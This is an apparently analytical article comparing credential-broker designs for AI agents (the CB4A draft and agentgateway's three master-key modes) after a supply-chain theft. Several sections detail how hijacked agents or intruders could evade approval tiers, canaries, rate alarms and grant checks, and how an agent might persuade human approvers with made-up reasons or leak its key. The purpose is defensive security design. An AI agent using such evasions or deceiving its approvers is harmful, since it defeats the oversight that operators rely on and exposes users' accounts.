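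Credentials that expire quickly reduce this work. PyPI warns that a thief can use an ordinary publishing token long after stealing it. LiteLLM has since adopted PyPI's alternative, Trusted Publishers, which issues a short-lived token for each release. Hartman also prefers short lifetimes to relying on revocation, because independent services may keep accepting a revoked token for a while after checking it once.

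Short token lifetimes are less useful against a thief who acts immediately. The code in Trivy could read tokens from the memory of running build jobs, and a five-minute token would still have been valid throughout the minute in which TeamPCP infected 47 packages. Short lifetimes also help little if the store contains refresh tokens.

Many of the credentials stolen in March had no expiry date. The Hacker News reports that on 2 July the FBI warned that criminals were likely to use them long after the theft. SOCRadar found a broker on Telegram offering more than 150 GB of the campaign's data for sale. A company that removed LiteLLM in March but never replaced its AWS key would still be exposed to whoever bought that data.

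## The CB4A draft: one component decides, another holds the credentials

Five days after thieves published the malicious versions of LiteLLM, Kenneth Hartman of the SANS Institute proposed a safer way to store AI agents' credentials. His Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A) splits the broker into two components. The policy component decides whether an agent may use a service and never handles credentials. The delivery component has access to the credentials and releases one only after the policy component approves. Hartman claims that an intruder who takes over one component does not gain the other.

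CB4A is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Hartman submitted it on 29 March 2026 without the backing of an IETF working group. It was due to expire after the standard six months, on 30 September, and Hartman does not appear to have published a second version. The draft describes a design and reports no implementation or test.

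No other draft has clearly replaced it either. An IETF working group adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), but that work covers how agents prove their identity. Hartman presents CB4A as covering the next step, which is storing the credentials and deciding who gets them. Sweeney (2026) proposes a separate design in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* and calls CB4A the closest existing work to that design's credential store.

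### One Slack request

In Hartman's example, an agent needs to post a weekly summary in a Slack channel.

1. The agent fills in a form, the "Task Request Envelope". It names the service, the action, the channel (#engineering), the permission needed and how long the agent needs it, here 60 seconds. It also gives a reason, "Post weekly standup summary". The agent signs the form with a digital identity that by default lasts an hour.
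2. The policy component checks the agent's identity and compares the request with the administrator's rules and the agent's usual behaviour. It can narrow the permission.
3. If it approves, it signs a decision stating the exact permission and duration, and sends this to the delivery component.
4. The delivery component fetches the long-lived Slack credential from a vault, uses it to obtain a temporary one, and erases the long-lived one from its memory. It does not judge whether the request is sensible.
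5. The agent receives the temporary credential and calls Slack directly. After a minute the credential expires.
6. The log records the agent, the decision, the approver, the permission and the service. Neither component can change or delete existing entries.

The policy component must ignore the reason on the form, because a hijacked agent could write a persuasive one. Hartman keeps the reason only for investigators. The sample log entry contains a hash of the form. The hash can show whether someone has altered the form but cannot reproduce its text, so the operator has to keep the forms as well.

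The form has no field for the message. An agent could get permission to post a summary and then post a customer's password, and neither component would detect it. Hartman wants the log to record how agents use credentials, but when an agent calls Slack directly, that information has to come from Slack's records.

The limit to one channel may not be enforced either. The permission in the example, "channels:write", does not specify a channel, and Hartman notes that the service determines how narrow a temporary credential can be. If Slack cannot issue a credential for #engineering alone, the agent can post in other channels too, even if the policy component approved only #engineering.

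### Three ways to give an agent access

| Model | What the agent holds | Services it works with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy adds the credential (Model A) | No real credential | Any | Every call passes through the proxy |
| Broker issues a temporary credential (Model B) | A real credential for seconds or minutes | Those that can issue one | A thief can copy it from the agent's memory |
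| Agent gets the long-lived credential until the broker revokes it (Model C) | The long-lived credential | Any | It keeps working if revocation fails |

Hartman recommends temporary credentials wherever a service can issue them. The broker is involved only at the start, so it does not slow down later calls, and the big cloud providers already issue such credentials on a massive scale. Hartman treats a proxy as a fallback because it adds a second network hop to every call, can become a bottleneck, and has to understand the request format of every service it handles. Hartman accepts handing over the long-lived credential only as a last resort for old services and advises against it for new ones.

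Hartman also calls the proxy a single point of failure and says temporary credentials avoid this. The difference is small when credentials last 60 seconds, because if the policy or delivery component fails, no agent can get a new credential and all of them lose access within about a minute.

### The case for putting the proxy first

Christian Posta argues in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* (2026) that the proxy is the only one of the three that "really works for AI agents today". In the first part of the same series, Posta calls Hartman's order of preference "backward" for most enterprises.

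CB4A protects a temporary credential by tying it to a key pair that the agent generates. The agent signs each request with its private key, so a thief who copies only the credential cannot use it. This technique, called DPoP, works only if the service checks the signature on every request. Posta's main objection is that the overwhelming majority of commercial online services do not check it. At those services, anyone who steals a temporary credential can use it until it expires.

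An agent may also give its credential away without being attacked. Posta describes an agent that asks for help with a task and hands over its API key while trying to solve the user's problem. A short credential lifetime limits the damage, but only the proxy keeps the real credential from the agent.

Many services also cannot turn a company login into a temporary credential for a particular user. Posta names GitHub, Slack, Salesforce and Jira. Instead, the user has to approve access in a browser, and the broker then has to store the resulting access and refresh tokens. Hartman lists GitHub as a service that can issue temporary credentials. They can both be right, because GitHub issues these credentials to an installed app for chosen repositories, while Posta is writing about agents that act for individual users.

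Posta's employer, Solo.io, sells a gateway that works as a proxy, so Posta has a commercial reason to prefer that model. But Posta also acknowledges the model's drawback, which is a database holding every user's credentials.

The two designs differ less in practice than in what they recommend. Hartman requires DPoP for temporary credentials. If a service doesn't support it, CB4A sends the agent's calls through a proxy, which checks the signature and then adds the real credential. If Posta is right about how few services check signatures, an operator who followed CB4A would use the proxy for most services. Hartman's Slack request would probably go through the proxy too.

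Hartman's advice on stopping agents from bypassing the broker also favours the proxy. Hartman wants the network to block direct connections between agents and the services the broker covers, but an agent with a temporary credential has to connect directly. One of Hartman's suggestions is a local program that intercepts each call and checks the credential before forwarding it, though this puts an intermediary back in the path of every call.

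The draft is inconsistent about the minimum protection. Its security section makes DPoP mandatory, but the smallest deployment that Hartman considers complete includes only temporary credentials and leaves both DPoP and the proxy for the next tier. A company that stopped there would give its agents credentials that any thief could use until they expired.

Sweeney's design also keeps real credentials away from the agent. A server makes each call for the agent and returns only the response. As in CB4A, the permission is tied to the agent's own key, but only this server has to check the signature, so Slack and GitHub do not have to adopt anything. The server can also enforce a limit such as ten calls per permission, because it handles every call.

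Red Hat's *The last mile* takes a middle position, recommending that companies start with services that enforce narrow permissions themselves, such as AWS, and use proxies or specially generated credentials for others. This is probably the best course for a company with many kinds of service. If AWS limits a credential to reading performance data, the agent can do little else with it. A service that gives broad access to anyone who holds its credential needs a proxy.

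### Who approves, and for how long

The policy component assigns every request to one of three tiers:

- **Automatic.** Low-risk requests that the rules allow and that fit the agent's usual behaviour get approval in under 10 milliseconds.
- **Human.** Moderate-risk or unusual requests go to a person's phone or other device. If nobody answers within five minutes, by default the broker refuses.
- **Human with strong authentication.** Destructive or administrative requests need a person to approve them using a method such as a physical security key. Codes sent by text message do not count.

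Hartman wants requests to go to the agent's owner, who knows what the agent normally does. For an agent that writes sales reports, the owner might be the sales team lead. To keep busy approvers attentive, Hartman proposes limits on how often an agent can ask, forced pauses after a run of approvals, and occasional tests that present a harmless request as suspicious. Hartman accepts that these measures will reduce careless approvals but not eliminate them.

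The human approver also sees the agent's stated reason, which the policy component must ignore. A hijacked agent can therefore try to persuade the person instead. Hartman rates the remaining risk from made-up reasons as "none" if operators follow the specification, but that is true only for automatic approval. Human approval would be safer if the screen showed the action and its target first and labelled the reason as the agent's own words.

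An agent cannot renew a temporary credential, so it has to submit a new form when the credential expires. On the SANS website, Hartman gives the example of an agent that monitors cloud servers and uses AWS, a database, Jira and Slack. If someone hijacks the agent while it holds a 60-second AWS credential, they get only that credential, because the broker has not yet issued the other three.

This is right about a thief who copies only what the agent already holds. A thief who controls the agent can submit more requests, and the policy component will automatically approve any that resemble the agent's normal work. Over an hour, the thief could obtain 60 one-minute credentials for each of the four services. Because each credential expires quickly, the broker gets many chances to refuse, but it has no grounds to refuse requests that look ordinary.

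### Canary credentials

A canary credential is a planted record that nobody should request. Hartman includes canaries even in the smallest deployment. Any access to one raises an alert and ends the agent's session. In the SANS article, the broker also revokes the agent's other credentials and quarantines all its sessions.

Canaries can expose thefts that ordinary logs and rate alarms would miss, because even a caller with a valid login has no legitimate reason to request one. Requesting a canary triggers an alert even if the thief makes only a few requests a day, as the thieves at Travelers may have done.

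The chance of catching a thief depends on which credentials the thief requests and how many. Suppose an operator hides 10 canaries among 1,000 credentials. A thief who requests all 1,000 will hit a canary. A thief who requests 100 at random has about a 65 percent chance of hitting at least one, and a thief who requests 10 at random has about a 10 percent chance. A hijacked agent that requests only its usual credentials never hits one.

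A thief who copies the whole store doesn't trigger the broker's canary alarm either, because the broker never receives a request. Hartman therefore recommends detecting the use of canaries at the services as well. For example, an operator could plant an AWS key with no useful permissions and set an alarm for any attempt to use it at AWS. The alarm would go off even if the thief tried the key months later from another computer.

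Agents choose which services to call, so one might mistakenly request a canary (a planted credential) whose name suited its task. Hartman's description of canary use as an "unambiguous" sign of compromise is therefore slightly too strong. Suspending the agent automatically is still sensible, since a false alarm interrupts only that agent's work.

### Outages and emergency access

If the policy component, delivery component, vault or log fails, the broker issues no new credentials. HashiCorp Vault similarly refuses requests it cannot log. If only the approval service fails, automatic approvals continue, but the broker refuses any request that needs a person's approval.

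When the broker refuses requests during an outage, staff come under pressure to build a secret way around it. Hartman instead proposes documented emergency access, which two people must authorize. It expires after 30 minutes by default, is recorded in the log, and must be reviewed afterward. This access bypasses the policy component, so it can be used when that component is down. It still needs a working vault and a working log, because the broker issues nothing without a log.

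Hartman does not explain how the emergency route gets a credential released. The delivery component is supposed to accept only decisions signed by the policy component, but emergency access bypasses the policy component. An operator would have to set up the delivery component to accept a second kind of approval, and a thief who could forge that approval would avoid all the ordinary rules.

### The threat list

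Hartman's summary mentions ten threats, but the appendix lists eleven.

| Threat | Severity | What Hartman thinks remains after the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at the delivery component | Critical | Credentials are in memory during issue |
| Slow revocation | High | Some services keep accepting a revoked credential for a while |
| Theft of a temporary credential | High | The thief may also take the agent's private key |
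| Bypassed or tired approvers | High | People make mistakes |
| Made-up reasons on a form | Medium | None |
| Several hijacked agents combining their permissions | High | A new system has not yet learned normal behaviour |
| Tampering with the log | High | An intruder may control both broker and log |
| Malicious values in a form | Medium to high | Low, if built correctly |
| Unofficial bypasses under pressure | High | Depends on management |
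| Impersonating an approver | High | Someone may steal a security key |
| Agents avoiding the broker | High | Some machines have open network access |

The list has no entry for an intruder who takes over the whole policy component. The closest entry is malicious values in a form, which Hartman addresses by checking every field and never running a field's contents as code.

### What an intruder gains from each component

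Hartman writes of the two components that "compromise of one does not yield the other". An intruder in the policy component finds no credentials there. This is a real benefit because that component reads forms written by agents, and attackers can influence what agents write. A malicious form that exploits a bug there does not directly expose a long-lived password.

But the delivery component acts on approvals that the policy component signs. An intruder who controls the policy component and one agent with a valid identity can have the agent request any credential, approve the request, and receive a temporary credential. If a broker serves 500 users with four services each, an intruder making one request a second could obtain temporary credentials for all 2,000 accounts in about 33 minutes. Each credential would expire after a minute, but the intruder would keep any emails or files copied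 in that time.

The log would show 2,000 approvals for one agent, and the intruder could not erase them. An operator watching the log could stop the theft partway through, and some of Hartman's controls could stop it automatically. Requesting a canary would end the agent's session, and the delivery component can revoke active credentials when monitoring reports an anomaly. But an intruder who knew which credentials were real could avoid the canaries, and the monitoring would have to recognize the burst quickly. Hartman does not set a fixed limit on how many credentials the delivery component may issue.

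Human approval might not stop it either. According to Hartman, an intruder in the policy component can grant only automatic approvals, because the higher tiers still need a person. But the policy component also chooses the tier, so the intruder could label deleting a database as low-risk. To prevent this, the delivery component would need its own list of dangerous actions and would need to check the human approver's signature for each one. Hartman calls for signed approvals but does not require the delivery component to check them. Adding that check and a cap on volume would break Hartman's rule that the delivery component makes no policy decisions, but the extra protection would justify breaking it.

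Hartman calls the delivery component "the highest-value target in the architecture" and rates a break-in there as the only critical threat. The component must hold the real credential in memory while it obtains the temporary one, an exposure Hartman calls "irreducible" for the recommended model. The controls are to erase each credential immediately after use, restrict the component's network access, and give nobody a command line on it.

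Erasing credentials helps against an intruder who copies the memory once. If the component handled ten requests a second and each took a fifth of a second, its memory would contain about two credentials at any moment. But an intruder who stayed for a day could collect every credential that agents used that day. These credentials are long-lived, so they would keep working until someone cancelled them, even after the operator removed the intruder.

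The intruder may not have to wait for agents to request credentials. The delivery component checks that the policy component has signed each approval, and an intruder who controls the delivery component can skip that check. Hartman expects the access rules on the vault's HSM to limit the damage, but does not require the vault to check for an approval before it releases a credential. If the vault accepts every request from the delivery component, the intruder can retrieve every credential in the vault.

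Small and hosted deployments weaken the separation further. On a personal computer, one program combines the delivery component and access to the vault, and an intruder with administrator rights on that computer can reach all of it. Hartman nonetheless writes that the same security properties hold at every scale, including this one. In the hosted version, one provider runs the policy component, delivery component, vault and log for many customers, so an administrator account that covered all four would defeat the separation for every customer at once.

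The separation survives a break-in at the delivery component only if something outside that component checks the approval before anyone can read a credential. Either the vault or the service that holds the key to the vault's encrypted records could do this.

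## agentgateway: three ways to hold the master key

In CB4A, an intruder who takes over the component that delivers credentials may be able to read every credential in the vault. Posta addressed this problem in the second article of the series on credential injection, written in August 2026 and revised in October. Posta compares three ways of holding the master key to a credential store by how much of the store an attacker can read after taking over the process that holds the key.

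The designs are for agentgateway, which Baeke (2026), in *agentgateway*, describes as an open-source gateway for AI traffic hosted by the Linux Foundation. The credential store belongs to the paid edition from Solo.io, Posta's employer, so the article is a vendor's account of its own product. Posta reports no outside test of it, but is unusually frank about what the two simpler designs fail to protect.

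Two programs handle each call. The gateway receives the agent's request, applies the company's rules and attaches the real credential. The controller keeps the encrypted credentials and decrypts each one when the gateway needs it. Posta accepts that the gateway must see the credential it is attaching. The designs are meant to protect the rest of the store, including the same user's other credentials.

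### Two layers of encryption and an owner label

Suppose an employee, Alice, connects an agent to GitHub. GitHub issues an access token and a refresh token, and the controller stores them in three steps:

1. It generates a new random data key and encrypts the tokens with it.
2. It encrypts the data key under the master key, or has the service that holds the master key do so.
3. It saves the encrypted tokens and the encrypted data key in its database.

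The controller has to recover the data key before it can read the tokens. It makes a new data key every time it saves the record, so a leaked data key cannot decrypt versions saved later. The master key encrypts only these 32-byte data keys, so an operator can keep the master key somewhere the controller cannot reach.

Both layers use AES-256-GCM, a form of encryption that also detects tampering. It can tie a record to a label, which need not be secret, and decryption fails if the caller supplies a different label. The label on the data key includes the service, such as api.github.com, and an owner value:

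**owner = HMAC(user ID)**

HMAC is a keyed hash, and the company's login system assigns the user ID to Alice. If someone who could edit the database copied Bob's encrypted GitHub tokens into Alice's record, the label would make decryption fail. Without it, Alice's agent would work in Bob's account. If the company changes to a login system that gives Alice a new ID, she must connect GitHub again.

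The label alone does not stop an intruder inside the controller, because the intruder can supply the correct label for every record. Which records the intruder can read depends on who holds the master key and who may use it.

### Mode 1: the master key beside the process

In Mode 1, the master key is stored in a Kubernetes Secret, the standard place for passwords and keys in the software that runs the controller. The controller reads the key once at startup and does all decryption in its own memory.

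Someone who copies only the database cannot read it. An intruder in the controller can also take the master key, then use another computer to decrypt every credential. This decryption leaves no log entries because the thief makes no requests. Posta notes that cluster administrators and anyone with a backup of the cluster's settings can also read the Secret. A thief with that backup and a backup of the credential database could therefore read every credential without touching the running system.

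Posta says the stolen key also opens future records. That is true while the operator keeps using the same master key and the thief can get newer copies of the database. A new master key would protect later records but not the copies already taken, so the operator would have to get the issuing services to cancel all the stored credentials.

Posta says nobody should use Mode 1 in production, but the sample configuration marks it as the default, so a company that installs the product without changing this setting gets Mode 1.

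### Mode 2: the master key in a separate service

Mode 2 moves the master key to AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), which never releases it. To read a credential, the controller sends KMS the encrypted data key and its label. KMS checks the label and returns the data key, and AWS CloudTrail logs the request.

An intruder can no longer leave with the master key. Each log entry also includes the label, so an investigator can later compute every employee's owner value, match it against the log, and list the credentials decrypted during the break-in. In Mode 1 the company would have to assume that it had lost every credential.

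The controller still has standing access to every record, so an intruder who controls it can request one data key after another. Posta writes that KMS stops a compromised controller from decrypting the store "silently, in bulk, and offline", but "in bulk" overstates the protection. AWS's default limit on such requests is 10,000 to 100,000 a second, depending on the region. Even at the lowest limit, an intruder could in principle read 20,000 credentials in two seconds. Posta concedes later in the article that the limits are high and that a theft can happen faster than the response to it.

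The operator can stop the theft by revoking the controller's permission to decrypt, but this protects only the credentials the intruder has not yet read. It also cuts off every agent in the company, because the controller needs the same permission for legitimate requests. Staff who are unsure whether an alert is real may therefore hesitate while the theft continues.

### Five extra decryptions a second

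A company stores 20,000 credentials. Its agents use each once a minute, and every use needs a decryption. The normal load is 20,000 ÷ 60, or about 333 decryptions a second.

In Mode 2, all 20,000 records are in scope, so under the exposure bound used for card vaults, the loss depends on how fast the thief steals records and how soon someone stops the theft.

| Thief's decryptions a second | Increase in total load | Time to read all 20,000 |
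|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 5 hours 33 minutes |
| 5 | 1.5% | 67 minutes |
| 50 | 15% | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| 9,667 (the rest of a 10,000 limit) | 2,900% | about 2 seconds |

At five a second, the thief empties the store in 67 minutes while raising the load by 1.5%. An alarm could detect that increase under a perfectly steady load, but agents' work varies by much more than that with office hours.

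A card vault is easier to protect with a rate limit because honest callers seldom need the real numbers. If a refunds program reveals 400 card numbers a day, a thief using it to take five a second would reach that total in 80 seconds. The operator could cap the program at a few reveals a minute without stopping refunds. A store of agent credentials has to allow 333 decryptions a second to keep the agents working, so any workable cap would also let a thief decrypt credentials quickly.

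KMS's own limits are a poor substitute for such a cap. AWS's *Request quotas* explains that the limits apply to the combined requests of all callers in an account and region, and that an operator can set an alarm at a chosen percentage of the limit. With a limit of 10,000 requests a second, an alarm at 5% would go off at 500 decryptions a second. A thief could add 166 a second without triggering it and finish in about two minutes.

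AWS will also lower a limit on request. If the company ran the controller in a separate AWS account and had the limit reduced to 400, the thief could make about 67 decryptions a second and would need five minutes. A limit low enough to hold the thief to five a second would reject legitimate requests whenever the agents were slightly busier than average.

Posta suggests alerts on unusual decryption rates and a few canary credentials. The canaries are more useful against a thief this slow. If the operator scatters 10 canaries among the 20,000 records, a thief who reads the store in random order will hit one after about 1,800 records on average, or six minutes at five a second. With 100 canaries, the average falls to about 200 records, or 40 seconds. But an intruder in the controller can watch which credentials agents use and skip the rest, including the canaries.

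The company could also compare the KMS log with the gateway's log. Every decryption at KMS should match an agent's request at the gateway, so a decryption of Bob's GitHub credential when his agent had made no request is a strong sign of theft. The controller would have to be unable to change the gateway's log, or the intruder could add false entries. This comparison finds the theft only after KMS has returned the data key, whereas Mode 3 requires evidence of a live request before KMS decrypts anything.

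### Mode 3: a grant for Alice's record

In Mode 3, the operator removes the controller's permission to decrypt. The controller keeps the encrypted records but can open one only when a separate program allows it. Posta calls this program the broker. Unlike the brokers in earlier sections, it stores no credentials and cannot decrypt any, so "grant broker" is a clearer name here.

A grant is a temporary permission in KMS. The grant broker can create one for the controller but not for itself, because AWS's rules fix the controller as the only recipient and decryption as the only permitted operation. When Alice's agent wants to read a file on GitHub, the steps are:

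1. The agent sends its request to the gateway with a login token, which the company's login system signed to show that the agent is acting for Alice.
2. The gateway checks the request against its rules. It then signs a proof that a live request exists. The proof names GitHub, contains a hash of Alice's user ID and a number that works only once, and expires after about 30 seconds.
3. The gateway sends the login token and the proof to the controller, which finds Alice's GitHub record but cannot open it.
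4. The controller passes both to the grant broker. The grant broker verifies Alice's login token against the login system's public keys, checks the gateway's signature on the proof, and makes sure that the proof is fresh and unused. It also applies the company's policy.
5. The grant broker computes Alice's owner value from the login token it has just verified. It asks KMS for a grant that lets the controller decrypt records with that owner value, that service and that connection's ID.
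6. The controller sends KMS the encrypted data key, its label and a grant token. KMS compares the label with the grant and returns the data key.
7. The controller decrypts the GitHub access token and gives it to the gateway, which calls GitHub. The grant broker then retires the grant.

AWS explains that a new grant can take a moment to reach all of KMS. The grant token lets the controller use the grant immediately in step 6. If the grant broker refuses in step 4, it creates no grant, and the controller returns an error without calling KMS to decrypt.

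The last step also needs care because the grant ends when the grant broker retires it. If the program crashed just before that, the permission would presumably remain until someone removed it, though it would still cover only Alice's GitHub record.

An agent that works overnight may have trouble with step 4. If Alice's login token expires at 6 p.m., the grant broker should refuse the agent's requests after that. The company could issue login tokens that last for days, but an intruder who stole one would then have longer to use it.

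### Why Alice's grant cannot open Bob's record

Suppose an intruder who has taken over the controller wants Bob's GitHub credential while Alice's grant is active. The intruder has Bob's encrypted data key and can send it to KMS with any label.

No label lets the intruder use Alice's grant to decrypt Bob's data key. Bob's label does not match the grant, because AWS applies this kind of grant only when the label in the request includes the values specified in the grant, and Alice's grant specifies her owner value. Alice's label matches the grant, but decryption fails because KMS encrypted Bob's data key with Bob's label.

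The intruder cannot easily get a grant for Bob either. A copy of Bob's login token, saved from an earlier request, meets only one of the grant broker's conditions. The intruder also needs a fresh proof signed by the gateway, and the controller does not have the gateway's signing key. An old proof fails because its number works only once. The intruder also cannot use a proof from Bob's GitHub request to get Bob's Slack credential, because the proof names the service.

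An ordinary KMS rule could not do the grant broker's job. When the controller sends a decryption request, KMS can identify the controller but not the person the request is for. An operator can write a rule that allows only Alice's records or only Bob's, but not one that allows the records of whoever is making the current request. The grant broker supplies that person's identity.

The protection depends on the permissions in AWS. The controller's configuration has an option for using the grant broker, with the values "off", "audit" and "enforce", but an intruder in the controller can ignore it. If an administrator chose "enforce" but forgot to remove the controller's old permission to decrypt, the store would have only Mode 2's protection against an intruder.

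### If another component falls too

An intruder who takes over only the grant broker cannot read any credentials, but could approve requests that the company's policy should refuse, or refuse every request and stop all the agents. Taking over CB4A's policy component is more dangerous, because an intruder who also controls one agent can use it to obtain any credential. In Mode 3, if an intruder controls the grant broker and one agent, the controller is still uncompromised and opens only the records of the user whose agent made the request.

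If the controller is also compromised, Mode 3 is no better than Mode 2, as Posta acknowledges. The intruder can have the grant broker create a grant for any owner and use it in the controller. At AWS's default limit of 50 new grants a second, an intruder who needed one grant per credential would open all 20,000 credentials in 6 minutes and 40 seconds.

The intruder might need far fewer grants. AWS's rules, as Posta describes them, fix the type of condition in a grant but not the owner value inside it. The intruder could perhaps create a single grant that names GitHub but no owner, which would match everybody's GitHub record. An operator who sets up Mode 3 should test whether the rules permit such a grant.

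Posta gives the grant broker its own accounts in Kubernetes and AWS, so a flaw in the controller does not automatically expose the broker. But if both run in one cluster, a thief with a cluster administrator's login can probably take over both. An AWS administrator who can edit permissions could also restore the controller's right to decrypt.

The gateway is the more worrying case because it reads what agents send, which strangers can influence. It also receives users' login tokens and can sign proofs. An intruder in the gateway could wait for Alice's agent to call GitHub, then sign a new proof that names Slack and request Alice's Slack credential, without breaking into the controller or the grant broker. Every check would pass unless the company's policy forbade that agent to use Slack. Posta's article does not work through this case because its question is about the controller.

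If the 20,000 credentials belong to 5,000 people with four services each, an intruder in the gateway could collect all four credentials of every person whose agent was active. The company could reduce that number by giving each agent a login token valid only for the services it needs, provided the grant broker's policy checked that restriction.

### Where the grants run out

Mode 3 makes each use of a credential slower and more complicated, and it gives the company another program to run and protect. Posta describes these drawbacks but gives no timings. Each use takes three requests to KMS, compared with one in Mode 2, because the grant broker must also create and retire a grant.

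In the October revision, Posta says that grants have a scaling problem and covers it in a separate article, Part 2.5, along with a variant that Posta would use instead. One likely difficulty is AWS's default limit of 50 new grants a second in each region. The company with 333 decryptions a second would need nearly seven times that, and under the default limit it could serve only 3,000 credentials, each used once a minute.

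The company could ask AWS for a higher limit on new grants, but it would also need a higher limit on retiring grants, which is separate and set at 50 a second. If AWS raised only the first limit, 333 grants would begin and 50 would end each second, so unused grants would accumulate at about 283 a second. By default, one master key can have 50,000 grants, and the company would reach that number in about three minutes. After that, agents could get credentials only as fast as old grants ended.

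The gateway could also keep each credential in memory and reuse it. To stay within 50 grants a second, it would have to keep each of the 20,000 credentials for 400 seconds, or nearly seven minutes. All of them would then be in the gateway's memory at almost any moment, so an intruder who copied that memory once would have the whole set. Reusing a few very busy credentials is reasonable, but reusing all of them would defeat much of the purpose of Mode 3.

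Part 3 of the series is to rebuild Mode 3 on HashiCorp Vault or OpenBao, an open-source version of the same software, for companies that do not use AWS. Posta warns that moving the master key there is not enough. If the controller can read a whole section of the vault, so can an intruder in the controller. HashiCorp Vault can tailor its rules to each user only when users log in themselves, but here the controller logs in for them. HashiCorp describes a similar fault in older access systems, where an agent that acts for a person but has no identity of its own inherits broad permissions.

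### What an intruder can still collect

Posta claims that in Mode 3 a compromised controller "can't mass decrypt, period". This is right about credentials that nobody is using. But the controller still decrypts every credential that an agent uses, and an intruder inside it can copy each one as it passes through.

In the busy company above, where agents use every credential once a minute, that intruder would have all 20,000 within a minute. The theft would need no extra decryptions, so rate alarms, canaries and a comparison of the logs would not detect it. The same is true in Modes 1 and 2. Mode 3 therefore helps in proportion to how many credentials are idle while the intruder is present.

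Many companies will have more idle credentials than that. If agents use 30% of the 20,000 in a day, an intruder who stays in the controller all day gets 6,000. In Mode 2, the same intruder could take all 20,000. Over a week, the total stays at 6,000 if people use the same services every day, but would reach about 18,400 if each day's 30% were a new random selection.

The intruder can also keep using these credentials after leaving. Each record holds both an access token and a refresh token, so when the controller opens Alice's record for one short call to GitHub, the intruder can copy both. The refresh token works until GitHub cancels it, even if the grant lasted only a second. Storing the two tokens in separate records, each with its own grant, would help against a brief break-in, because most calls need only the access token. An intruder who stayed for a day would probably see the refresh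 tokens too, as the controller used them to replace expired access tokens.

A company can reduce the number of credentials an intruder could collect each day by running several controllers, each with its own database and AWS permissions. With ten controllers and 2,000 credentials behind each, an intruder in one would collect about 600 a day. This limits the damage from a stolen login or a mistake in one controller's settings, but a malicious software update, like the one that reached LiteLLM's users, could take over all ten at once.
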